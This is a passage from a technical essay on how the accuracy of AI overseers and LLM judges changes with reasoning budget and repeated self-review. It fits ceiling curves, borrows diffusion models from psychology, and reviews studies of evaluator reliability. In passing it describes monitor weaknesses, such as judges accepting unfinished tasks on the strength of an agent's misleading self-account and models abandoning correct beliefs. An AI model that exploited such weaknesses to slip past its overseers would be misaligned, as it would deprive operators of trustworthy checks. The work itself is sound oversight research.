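Subtracting Upp from both sides of the recurrence shows that each round multiplies the distance from Upp by α = CL − CS. After t rounds,

Acc_t = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc_0).

Suppose an overseer's first verdict is right 70% of the time, and each round of review keeps 95% of right verdicts and corrects 20% of wrong ones. Then Upp is 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and α is 0.75. Accuracy rises to 72.5% after one round, 74.4% after two and 77.6% after five. At 80% accuracy, each round would change 4% of all verdicts from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, so accuracy would stay at 80%.

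Expressed as the odds of a right verdict, the ceiling is CS/(1 − CL), here 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1. Halving the share of right verdicts overturned or doubling the share of wrong ones corrected would double these odds. Either improvement raises the ceiling to 88.9%, but accuracy approaches it faster with the second, which lowers α to 0.55, compared with 0.775 for the first.

Upp stands for "upper bound", but accuracy can also fall towards it. If the first verdict were right 90% of the time, the same review process would reduce accuracy to 87.5% after one round and eventually to 80%. Yang and colleagues showed this convergence with Llama3-8B, a small open model. They varied its starting accuracy from 0% to 100%, and it always ended at the same level. A review process that helps a weak overseer can therefore make a stronger one less accurate, unless the stronger one is also better at reviewing.

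Operators who care about misses and false alarms separately should apply the recurrence to faulty and sound outputs separately. If each round on faulty outputs changes 20% of passes to flags and 5% of flags to passes, the detection rate approaches 80%. If each round on sound outputs changes 10% of passes to flags and 30% of flags to passes, the false alarm rate approaches 25%, however low it was at first.

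Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The eight datasets covered mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general questions. For each pair of model and dataset, they measured the starting accuracy, CL and CS from a single round, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with actual accuracy over five rounds. The predicted and actual curves were close, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it.

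That is encouraging for forecasts made from one round, but the models are old and far weaker than those in use in late 2026. They were also revising their own answers rather than judging another system's work. Five rounds are few for testing a ceiling when convergence is slow, since with an α of 0.75, 24% of the original gap remains after five rounds. Yang and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover long chains of thought.

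The theory also assumes that CL and CS stay constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues found this nearly true for Llama3-8B, but it may not hold when some mistakes are much easier to correct than others. Suppose 30% of verdicts start out wrong. Half of these are correctable, and each round corrects 40% of the correctable ones that remain. The other half are never corrected, and no right verdict is ever overturned. CS is 20% in the first round, so the formula predicts that accuracy will approach 100%. But as the correctable mistakes run out, CS drops to 15% in the second round and 11% in the third, and accuracy never passes 85%. An operator can check for this by measuring CS again in those rounds.

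### The exponential curve in psychology

Psychologists had used a similar curve to describe how accuracy grows with time. Wayne Wickelgren's speed-accuracy function is

d′ = A × (1 − exp(−β(T − δ))),

where A is the ceiling, β is the speed of approach and δ is the time before any useful evidence arrives. Until then, d′ is zero.

The self-correction curve has the same exponential shape as Wickelgren's function, so both close a constant share of the remaining gap in each unit of time. For self-correction, β equals −ln α, which is 0.29 per round when α is 0.75. Wickelgren's function starts from chance, whereas self-correction starts from the accuracy of the first answer and can go down. Wickelgren's function also uses d′, while the self-correction curve uses accuracy. A curve that is exactly exponential in accuracy isn't exactly exponential in d′, so an operator must choose a scale before fitting.

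The choice between an exponential curve and Ratcliff's can matter more. Suppose accuracy follows the variable-drift example, with 81.4% at 4 units, 87.6% at 8 and 90.5% at 12. An exponential curve with δ at zero can match the first and last values and miss the middle one by only a point. It levels off at 91.4%, but the true curve passes that level by 16 units and continues to 97.7%. An operator who relied on the exponential curve would conclude that deliberation beyond 12 units was nearly useless, when it could still remove about three quarters of the errors.

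### Fitting a ceiling to pilot data

A pilot study needs cases with known correct verdicts, judged at several budgets. Using the same cases at every budget makes the comparison more precise, because differences between cases then affect all the measurements alike. The operator converts each accuracy to z, as when testing the simple model. Rearranging the variable-drift formula gives

1/z² = η²/μ² + (s²/μ²) × (1/T).

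Plotting 1/z² against 1/T should therefore give a straight line. The line meets the vertical axis where 1/T is zero, which represents an unlimited budget, so its height there is the value of 1/z² at the accuracy ceiling. In the example, an accuracy of 81.4% at 4 units gives a 1/z² of 1.25, and 92.1% at 16 units gives 0.5. The line through these points meets the axis at 0.25, so the limiting z is 2 and the ceiling is 97.7%.

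With real data, this plot is mainly useful for checking the shape. Small errors in accuracies near 50% cause huge errors in 1/z², so the final estimate should come from fitting the accuracy formula directly, with more weight on the more precise measurements. If the two error rates differ, the operator should fit d′ instead. If the line meets the axis at or below zero, there is no sign of a ceiling at the budgets tested.

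Accuracy measurements at small budgets are of little help in estimating the ceiling because η has almost no effect on them. The three curves below have very different ceilings but nearly coincide up to 4 units.

| μ/s | η/s | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 16 units | 64 units | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.40 | 69.2% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 87.4% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 68.6% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 92.1% | 96.3% | 97.7% |
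| 0.47 | 0 | 68.1% | 74.7% | 82.6% | 97.0% | over 99.9% | 100% |

With 500 cases at each budget, a measured accuracy between 70% and 80% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a pilot limited to the first three budgets couldn't distinguish these curves. An operator would need more than 4,000 cases to separate the last two at 4 units, where they differ by 1.2 points. At 16 units the same curves differ by about 5 points, and 500 cases are enough. Part of the pilot's compute should therefore go to at least one budget large enough that the curve has visibly bent, even if that means judging fewer cases.

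Fitting the self-correction curve requires only one round of review, but the estimated ceiling then depends on a small number of changed verdicts. In a pilot of 200 cases with the probabilities from the earlier example, review would overturn about 7 right verdicts and correct about 12 wrong ones. Raising both CL and CS by one standard error gives a ceiling of 89%, and lowering both by the same amount gives 68%. The lower figure is below the starting accuracy of 70%, so the pilot couldn't establish whether further review would help.

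Mistakes in the pilot's answer key can also look like a ceiling. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect overseer appears to level off at 97%. Before concluding that an overseer has reached its limit, an operator should recheck the labels of the cases it still gets wrong at the largest budget. Real accuracy sometimes falls when reasoning runs too long, but the variable-drift and leaky curves can't turn downward, so even a good fit is reliable only within the range of budgets tested.

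## Checking whether a language model's reasoning fits these models

A curve can fit an overseer's accuracy even if the overseer isn't doing anything like accumulating evidence. This doesn't matter at the budgets where the operator measured accuracy, but it does when the operator forecasts accuracy at a much larger budget or applies a drift rate from short outputs to long ones. Such forecasts depend on four assumptions: the overseer keeps gaining new evidence as it reasons, each piece is roughly independent of the last, harder cases take longer, and the overseer commits to an answer once it has enough evidence. Researchers have tested all four on language models, though mostly with puzzles and games.

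### When evidence comes from outside

The first two assumptions are most plausible for an overseer that collects results one at a time, for instance by running tests on a program. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a game of this sort. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is biased. With the best possible play, the player finds it in 67.8% of games. By comparing players with that standard, Guiomar and colleagues distinguished how much players lost by pressing unhelpful buttons from how much they lost by misreading the results.

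More reasoning mainly helped the models read the results. Across eight models, high reasoning effort reduced the loss from misreading results by an average of 10.9 percentage points compared with low effort, but reduced the loss from unhelpful presses by only 3.0 points. At high effort, success was an average of 40 points higher in the longest games than in the shortest. Models that had to answer with a single token gained only about 3 points from the same extra evidence.

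Guiomar and colleagues also estimated how a result's weight in the final choice depended on when it arrived. Their memory parameter works like the leak rate k in the leaky model, so at zero all results count equally. High effort moved the parameter towards zero. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until around round 11, then A. The internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, followed this switch within a few rounds at high effort but stayed near C at low effort.

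So reasoning models can accumulate evidence well. But time in this game is measured in button presses, and the game is designed so that each press adds a new, independent result. An overseer that judges a finished proof has all its evidence in the prompt before it starts writing, so we can't infer much from the game about what another 1,000 tokens would add.

### When the evidence is already in the prompt

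In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) studied what thinking adds once a model has seen all the evidence. They showed a model one letter per conversational turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard sequence had 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Its coherence, the difference between the two counts divided by the total number of target letters, was 0.10. Lower coherence means the counts are closer. Other conditions used 20 or 60 letters, coherences from 0.05 to 0.20, or a sequence in which about a fifth of the letters were distractors. After the last letter, the model answered either directly or after up to 4,096 tokens of thinking. The preceding conversation was the same in both cases.

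The seven models had between 4 billion and 276 billion parameters, though none used more than 12 billion per token. For each model, Xue and colleagues estimated an evidence weight for every position in the sequence. This weight measures how much a target letter at that position moves the model's final preference. A model that counts correctly gives every position the same weight.

When the models answered directly, they did worse on average than an uninformed guess in all but the two conditions with the highest coherence, as measured by the probability they gave to the correct letter. The last few letters had by far the most weight in these answers, the first had a little, and those in between had hardly any. Thinking improved the answers at every length and coherence and made the weights nearly equal.

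Direct answers also got worse as sequences grew longer, whereas independent errors would have made them better. At a coherence of 0.10, the gap between the counts is 2 in 20 letters, 4 in 40 and 6 in 60. If each letter added an independent error of about one count, the typical total error would be 4.5, 6.3 and 7.7. The gap grows faster than the error, so accuracy would rise from 67% to 74% and then 78%.

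The length of the thinking is even harder to reconcile with simple diffusion. Suppose each stretch of thinking took a noisy sample of the letters and added it to a running total. The drift would depend on coherence alone, so 60 letters would take no longer than 20. Cutting coherence from 0.20 to 0.05 would divide the drift by four, so the model would need 16 times as long for the same accuracy, or up to four times as long if it kept the same boundary. Xue and colleagues found instead that, in every model, thinking grew markedly with the number of letters, while higher coherence shortened it only modestly. Distractors made little difference, although they left fewer letters that counted as evidence. Thinking seems to take longer with more letters because the model goes through the list, whichever letters it contains.

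If the model never sampled the same letter twice, it would run out of letters sooner on a short sequence. But reading each letter once and stopping at the end of the list is counting, so this assumption doesn't support the diffusion account. The analysis also kept trials that reached the 4,096-token limit, which might have hidden some of the effect of coherence.

The models' written reasoning supports the idea that they were counting. In the traces that Xue and colleagues inspected, the model went back through the letters in order, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes checked them. When it answered, its attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last, much as in direct answers, but it also attended to the written counts. Thinking therefore seems to construct a total that the model didn't have, without new evidence. Xue and colleagues don't rule out that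 the model had already formed a count while reading the letters and that thinking only made it easier to use. They chose the displayed traces as illustrations, and the model's attention to the written counts doesn't prove that those counts influenced its answer. They propose giving a model correct intermediate counts, or filler text of the same length, to see how much of the benefit of thinking comes from the counts.

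In *Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles in which a simple machine moves from state to state as it reads symbols. The reasoning length at which a model was most likely to be right was greater for puzzles with more moves to follow, but it didn't depend on how many states the machine had.

Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the thinking steps had minimal causal effect on answers to mathematical questions. If these steps are spread evenly, they are not a serious problem for a forecast, because they only lower the average drift per token. They matter more if most of them come after the model has found its answer.

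### Reasoning length and human response times

The strongest evidence for the analogy comes from comparing models with people. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that the length of a model's chain of thought predicts how long people take, both across problems within a task and across tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report the correlations for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on seven tasks. Within tasks, the correlation averaged 0.57, so length accounted for about a third of the variation in people's times. Across tasks it was 0.97, but with only seven data points.

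The finding has held up in other models and in more detailed comparisons. Hu and Wang tested two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family on six of the tasks and found a positive correlation in every case, from 0.24 to 0.91. They also compared easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums with and without a carried digit. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more on the version that people find harder. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was written in digits but not in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern.

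Problem length alone could produce such correlations, since longer questions take longer to read and restate. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for length statistically and still found a correlation with human response times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) covers content moderation decisions, the task closest to an overseer's. Both people and models took longer when the options were closer, as a diffusion account predicts.

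*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found an exception in judgements about invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer, but the reasoning models as a group showed no general correspondence. The match also depends on training. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces had an average correlation with human times of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

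Hu and Wang summarize three objections that critics have raised to the work of de Varda and colleagues. First, a model may write at length out of habit, as when it produces a long trace for 2 + 2. Second, the text may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Third, two systems can behave alike for different reasons, as a bird and a car both get from one place to another. The arithmetic comparisons answer much of the first objection. De Varda and colleagues largely accept the third, since they argue that the match reflects how much work problems require, not how people or models do that work.

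That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't support the diffusion model in particular. A sum with three numbers takes more steps than a sum with two, for a person or a model, so any procedure that works through the steps will take longer. To support diffusion specifically, an experiment has to hold the number of steps fixed and vary only how evenly balanced the evidence is. The letter-counting study did this and found a weak effect. The content moderation study found that the balance of evidence matters, perhaps because a close dilemma gives a model more considerations to write about.

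Slow errors are another predicted pattern with more than one possible explanation. When drift varies between cases, wrong answers take longer on average than right ones. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, a 2025 study of surgery exam questions, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when wrong and 2.0 when right. But questions that need more steps would also take longer to answer and lead to more errors, which could produce the same gap.

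### Committing too early and reopening a settled question

In Wald's test, the decision-maker stops when its evidence reaches a boundary, and the boundary determines the error rate. Two recent studies tracked a model's beliefs as it reasoned and found departures from this rule in both directions.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, had models that can't see images answer multiple-choice questions about pictures by questioning an unreliable vision model. Each reply came with a score for how consistently the vision model gave it. Nguyen and colleagues then replayed two models' conversations and, after every reply, asked the model how likely each option was. On everyday scenes, the smaller model (7 billion parameters) was more than 70% confident after the first reply in 46% of cases, compared with 13% for the larger model (122 billion).

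The smaller model's confidence bore little relation to the evidence. Its average belief in the correct option started at 25% and ended at about 32%, but when it stopped, it reported 89% confidence in its right answers and 93% in its wrong ones. A calibrated decision-maker that stops at 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time, while this model was right about 40% of the time on everyday scenes. Its reported beliefs may differ from what drove its answers, but an operator who used them as a stopping boundary would badly underestimate the error rate.

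The smaller model was also more likely to ask questions that invited agreement, such as whether its current answer was correct. These made up 23% of its questions after the first round, compared with 15% for the larger model and 13% for people. Evidence from such questions isn't independent of earlier evidence, because the language model's current belief influences what it asks next. An early mistake can then reinforce itself, as it does in the leaky model when k is negative.

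*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model reached the right belief about its opponent and then gave it up. The model played a repeated game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect, against an opponent that followed one of five fixed strategies. It saw the last ten rounds. The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence and made the model say which strategy it faced and what it would do.

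With reasoning, the model correctly identified an opponent that always cooperates 88% of the time, up from 2%. For tit-for-tat, which copies the player's previous move, the rate rose only from 49% to 51%, and the probability of the best action fell from 71% to 35%. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that the model ended with the wrong belief, it had held the right one earlier.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because a running total also wanders. Many paths that end at the wrong boundary are on the right side for a while first, and with no drift, a third of the paths that end at the wrong boundary get at least halfway to the correct one. Some of the reversals may also have been reasonable, since tit-for-tat looks just like constant defection once both players keep defecting.

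One trace is harder to explain this way. The model's belief in tit-for-tat rose to nearly 100% around sentence 50 and stayed there until sentence 67, when the model returned to an old defection in the history. By sentence 75 the belief had vanished. A sequential rule would have stopped well before then. The model had also received no new evidence, because the whole history was in the prompt from the start.

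An operator can check for this kind of instability without knowing its cause. Calibrated beliefs don't change in a predictable direction, so the average of an overseer's later beliefs must equal its present one. If it is 99% sure of a verdict, it gives the other verdict a probability of 1%. If that probability later rises to at least 50% in a share q of cases, those cases contribute at least q × 50% to the average. The average must stay at 1%, so q is at most 2%. An overseer that reverses such verdicts in 10% of cases isn't accumulating evidence properly, whatever its final accuracy.

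The operator's control over the boundary is also uncertain. Hu and Wang found that the effort setting of the gpt-oss models hardly changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere. They conclude that the setting only caps length, and that training determines how much the model writes on each problem. But in the button game, the effort setting made a large difference to several models, including gpt-oss-20b. The results probably differ because simple sums need few tokens at any setting. An operator should therefore record how many tokens the overseer actually uses at each setting before treating the setting as a budget.

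### What an average accuracy curve can and can't support

The diffusion formulas can describe average accuracy correctly even if no individual case follows them. If an overseer guesses until it has finished working through an output, and is then always right, its accuracy on each case jumps from 50% to 100%. The average over many cases still rises smoothly, because some outputs take longer to work through than others. With the shares in the last column below, the average equals the diffusion curve for v/s = 0.5.

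| Budget (thousands of tokens) | Average accuracy | Share of cases the overseer has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 38% |
| 2 | 76% | 52% |
| 4 | 84% | 68% |
| 8 | 92% | 84% |
| 16 | 98% | 95% |

Average accuracy should therefore still show diminishing returns as deliberation increases, and it should reach a ceiling if the overseer finishes some cases with the wrong verdict. An operator can use the fitted curve for new cases of the same kind and length, within the range of budgets tested. Harder cases should also still take longer, provided "harder" includes having more to check.

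Errors in the steps themselves would change the picture again. Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, taught people how neighbouring lights in a chain of five were connected and asked them to predict one light from another. With a 5-second limit, people did worse even on neighbouring lights, and accuracy didn't collapse on distant ones. They seemed to follow the same steps with more errors in each. If each of n steps has a probability p of flipping the answer, two flips cancel out, and

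accuracy = ½ × (1 + (1 − 2p)^n).

If each step has a 10% chance of error, accuracy is 90% after one step and 70% after four. Halving the chance of error raises these figures to 95% and 83%. Extra compute helps this kind of overseer by making each step more reliable, and a longer output lowers accuracy unless the compute budget grows with it.

The rule that halving the drift quadruples the time has no comparable support, and the letter-counting results are evidence against it. To find out which rule applies, an operator can plant the same kind of fault in short outputs and in outputs twice as long, then compare the budgets needed for equal accuracy. The budgets will be the same if length doesn't affect the drift. The longer outputs will need about twice the budget if the overseer works through them item by item, and four times the budget if doubling the length halves the drift.

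The savings from sequential stopping don't automatically carry over either. They depend on a running total that measures the evidence correctly, and neither a model's stated confidence nor its decision to stop writing is a reliable substitute. Forecasts of near-perfect accuracy at very large budgets are the least safe, because they depend on errors staying independent over a long chain of thought. Both belief studies found that models build on their earlier mistakes.

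## Measuring accuracy as one verdict is reasoned for longer

An operator can have the overseer judge the same cases at several reasoning budgets and plot its accuracy, rather than rely on a forecast. In most published measurements, some reasoning gives higher accuracy than none. Results differ on whether a lot of reasoning beats a little, partly because researchers have varied the amount of reasoning in different ways.

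### A measurement procedure

The operator needs cases with known correct verdicts, and then takes five steps:

1. Collect sound and faulty outputs, with a much larger share of faulty ones than in ordinary use. With only 10 faulty cases, a measured detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. With 200, the standard error is 3 points.
2. Sort the cases by difficulty before the overseer judges them.
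3. Judge every case at every budget, starting with no reasoning and then roughly doubling the budget each time.
4. Run at least one budget twice, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
5. For each budget, record the miss rate, the false alarm rate, the tokens the overseer actually used, and the share of cases on which it ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, compared language models' verdicts on 200 olympiad solutions with those of human graders. The models also saw a reference solution. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the graders on 84% of the proofs at both its default setting, which used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof, and its high setting, which used about 10,400. The graders failed 71.5% of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them that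 often.

Overall accuracy stayed at 84%, but the mix of errors changed slightly. Grayzel's published scores imply that misses fell from 29 to 26 among the 143 proofs that the graders had failed, while false alarms rose from 3 to 6 among the 57 they had passed. These changes could easily be due to chance, but a larger offsetting shift would matter to an operator, and overall accuracy still wouldn't show it.

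Using the same proofs at both settings made the comparison more precise. Ten verdicts changed, five for the better and five for the worse. If r verdicts change from wrong to right and w from right to wrong among n cases, then

change in accuracy = (r − w)/n, with a standard error of about √(r + w)/n.

The standard error here is 1.6 points. It would have been 3.7 points with a different set of 200 proofs at each setting. Even with the smaller standard error, the true gain could be up to about 3 points, which would eliminate a fifth of the judge's errors.

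Running a judge more than once at the same budget shows how many verdicts change by chance. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested models that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer. Rerunning the same judge on the same recordings, with some randomness in its word choice, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Gemini's ten changes in 200 are 5%, slightly below that range. Grayzel also ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, four times on the same proofs at the same setting, and its agreement ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. With only one run per budget, chance could therefore create or hide a gain of several points.

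A measure of difficulty should not depend on the overseer. Sun and colleagues built a hard subset of 284 recordings, mostly ones their human annotators had disagreed on. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a detection rate of 88.9% on all 1,019 recordings and 69.7% on the hard ones. An operator who saw only the first figure would overestimate how well the judge handles the cases where more reasoning might be worthwhile.

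### Long verdicts and lengthened verdicts

Harder cases tend to get longer reasoning, so comparing the accuracy of short and long verdicts in an operator's log mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of difficulty. The log therefore can't replace the experiment.

Suppose an overseer writes 1,000 tokens on easy cases and is right 95% of the time, and writes 8,000 tokens on hard cases and is right 70% of the time. The long verdicts are 25 points less accurate, but if the overseer would have been right on only 55% of the hard cases after 1,000 tokens, the extra reasoning improved its accuracy on them by 15 points. To measure this, the operator has to run the overseer on the same hard cases at both token budgets.

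Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model, on solving problems rather than judging answers. When the model chose its own length, it was right 54.2% of the time on outputs of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3% on outputs of 12,000 to 16,000. Forced outputs grouped by length showed a similar decline, and they conclude that long reasoning does harm even when it isn't forced. But when they gave every competition problem the same budget, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 55.8% as that budget increased from 6,000 to 12,000 tokens. The longer outputs may have included a larger share of hard problems, which could explain the difference.

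Zhou and colleagues set the length of reasoning by budget forcing. If the model tries to stop too early, they append the word "Wait" so that it continues. When it reaches the budget, they insert the marker that ends its reasoning, and it has to answer. Forcing removes the selection problem but can distort the reasoning, because "Wait" hints that something is wrong and a sudden stop can interrupt a calculation.

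A plain limit on output length can be worse, because the model may never reach an answer. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), doubling the limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens on questions about accounting, auditing and law raised accuracy by only 0.21%, with a margin of error of 2.6%. The share of responses without a readable answer fell from 15.9% to 14.0%. With the larger limit, 130 questions gained a readable answer, but 103 others lost theirs. In most responses that hit the limit, the model was still going back and forth between readings of a statute.

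*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) cuts off a 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning and then reads the probability the model gives to each option, so every run yields an answer. Budgets up to 256 tokens did not significantly improve accuracy, because the model was still restating the task. Accuracy rose at every budget tested from 512 tokens upwards, mainly on hard questions with several steps, and reached 94.8% at 4,096. Psychologists model this kind of delayed start as non-decision time. An operator who tested only up to 256 tokens would have missed the rise.

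### Reasoning about whole answers and single steps

The most detailed study of reasoning models as evaluators is *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, by Kim, Wu and colleagues. They used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to mathematical problems. People had marked the first paragraph in each solution that contained an error, if there was one, and the evaluator had to find that paragraph. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the evaluator's reported errors that are real and correctly located, with recall, the share of real errors that it locates.

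A reasoning model either wrote one chain of thought about the whole solution or a separate chain about each step.

| Evaluator | F1, one chain for the whole solution | F1, one chain per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 78.6 |

The extra checking helped more on harder problems. Checking each step lowered the strongest evaluator's F1 score from 83.9 to 80.3 on grade-school problems but raised it from 67.7 to 75.0 on Omni-MATH, the hardest source for that model. With one chain, the same model beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model more than twice its size, which scored 61.2.

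Kim and colleagues got more reasoning tokens from an evaluator by switching to a reasoning model or by asking about each step, not by having it reason longer about one verdict. Their results therefore support a narrower claim than their conclusion that an evaluator improves steadily as it generates more reasoning tokens. Asking about each step also stops the evaluator from skipping any, which may help regardless of how many tokens it writes.

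Checking every step can also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a sound step 3% of the time, independently of the others, about 22% of sound eight-step solutions get at least one flag. Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step evaluators often rejected solutions with correct final answers. But when they examined 90 of those rejections by hand, 44.4% of the flagged steps did contain errors, so in those cases the solver had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. If the operator labels cases by their final answers alone, an overseer's measured accuracy will fall as it gets better at finding such errors.

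Kim and colleagues then tested whether better evaluation could replace more generation. Three generators wrote 64 answers to each of 4,680 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Evaluators that return only a score chose among all 64 answers, while reasoning evaluators, which use more compute per answer, chose among 8 to keep the total compute comparable. The reasoning evaluators did better by 4.3% to 6.6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that compute used for evaluation can be as effective as compute used for generation.

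This is good evidence that a strong evaluator with 8 candidates can beat a weaker one with 64. It is weaker evidence about how to divide a budget once an operator has chosen an evaluator, because the evaluators also differed in training and size. The score-only evaluators gained little from the later candidates and sometimes lost accuracy, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that they score highly. In this experiment, step-by-step checking alone used more compute than a single chain of reasoning about the whole answer but was no better.

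### Turning reasoning on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a simpler comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They ran three small Qwen 3 models with and without thinking on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and guessing gives 50%. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for the first response couldn't raise the score.

| Accuracy without and with thinking | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
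|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% to 83.0% | 86.5% to 93.0% | 95.1% to 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% to 46.6% | 46.6% to 60.1% | 60.1% to 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% to 48.1% | 71.6% to 71.7% | 84.2% to 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% to 70.3% | 65.8% to 86.9% | 77.1% to 96.1% |

Averaged over the four categories, thinking raised the largest model's accuracy by 10.5 points while using 1.82 times the FLOPs. The gains were small where the model was already nearly always right, as on ordinary chat, and where the task was too hard for it, as on hard chat for the smallest model. Between these extremes, the gains were often above 10 points.

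On safety, by contrast, thinking raised the largest model's accuracy by 3.5 points, but giving it a written list of criteria without thinking raised accuracy by 11 points, to 95.3%, with less compute. Jayarao and colleagues point out that safety judgements depend on a specific policy. A model that doesn't know the policy can't work it out by thinking for longer.

The small-judge study by Laddha and colleagues found less benefit from longer reasoning. Thirteen of its judges could run with both a 10-token and an 8,192-token limit. Eight of them did better with the short limit on mathematics, and eight did better with the long limit on general reasoning. Across all eight benchmarks, the judges that gained most from reasoning started out weak. The smallest Llama model, for example, rose from 43.2% to 65.5%. All four judges that scored above 88% with a one-word verdict lost 0.6 to 2.4 points when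 they reasoned. With almost 65,000 judgements at each setting, these losses are too large to be due to chance.

They may not result from longer reasoning either. The short prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, while the long one asked it to reason step by step. The labels also depended only on the final answer, so a reasoning judge that rejected a correct answer reached through faulty working would have been marked wrong. Laddha and colleagues tested no budgets between 10 and 8,192 tokens, so their results can't show whether accuracy changes gradually or peaks in between.

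### When more reasoning adds almost nothing

In *PLAYLISTEVAL*, Islam and Song (2026) tested four reasoning settings of one judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judge chose between two answers to a question about roughly 100 hours of video. The answers differed only in visual details, such as the colour of an object. Because no model can take in the whole collection, a search tool first picked 64 clips of 30 seconds each, and the judge received two frames from each clip along with the sound.

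| Reasoning setting | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51.7% | 364 |
| Low | 59.2% | 1,035 |
| Medium | 59.5% | 1,447 |
| High | 59.7% | 1,948 |

Light reasoning raised the judge's accuracy from near chance to about 59%. Going from low to high reasoning nearly doubled the output but raised accuracy by only half a percentage point, well within the standard error of about 2 points for 630 pairs. Islam and Song write that output more than quintupled between low and high, but their token counts show that increase only between minimal and high.

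They argue that the bottleneck was finding the evidence. In 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong, they traced about 61% of the errors to the search tool, which had missed the deciding clip. In another 15%, the tool had found the clip, but neither frame showed the deciding moment, so the judge still lacked the evidence it needed. Only 16% were errors of reasoning.

Flash-Lite wasn't one of those four judges. Failing to find the relevant clips explains only part of its difficulty. When Islam and Song limited the search to the two relevant segments, about an hour of video, its accuracy rose from 59.5% to 63.9%. Human annotators agreed with the intended answer 93% of the time. Repeating the four settings on the narrower search would show whether reasoning helps more when the evidence is easier to find.

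Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in judges of computer-using agents. A stronger thinking setting improved the weakest judge by a few points and the best judges hardly at all. The most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judge saw shifted it by less than half a point. If the agent's account is misleading, longer reasoning may only give the judge a better argument for the wrong verdict.

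Longer reasoning can improve accuracy on a task even when one judge's curve is flat. On Grayzel's proofs, GPT-OSS-120B went from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting. At minimal effort it was barely better than a judge that rejected every proof, which would have scored 68.5% on that sample. Gemini's curve was flat, but it started at 2,400 tokens, and its accuracy may have risen before that point.

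### When accuracy falls

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several studies in which accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines. Researchers call this decline overthinking. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The tasks were designed to have this effect, so they show that a decline is possible but not how common it is.

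Zhou and colleagues measured how overthinking varies with problem difficulty. They forced two 32-billion-parameter models to reason for between 500 and 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. On MATH-500, the token budget that gave the highest accuracy rose from about 1,000 for the easiest problems (level 1) to about 7,500 for the hardest (level 5). On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

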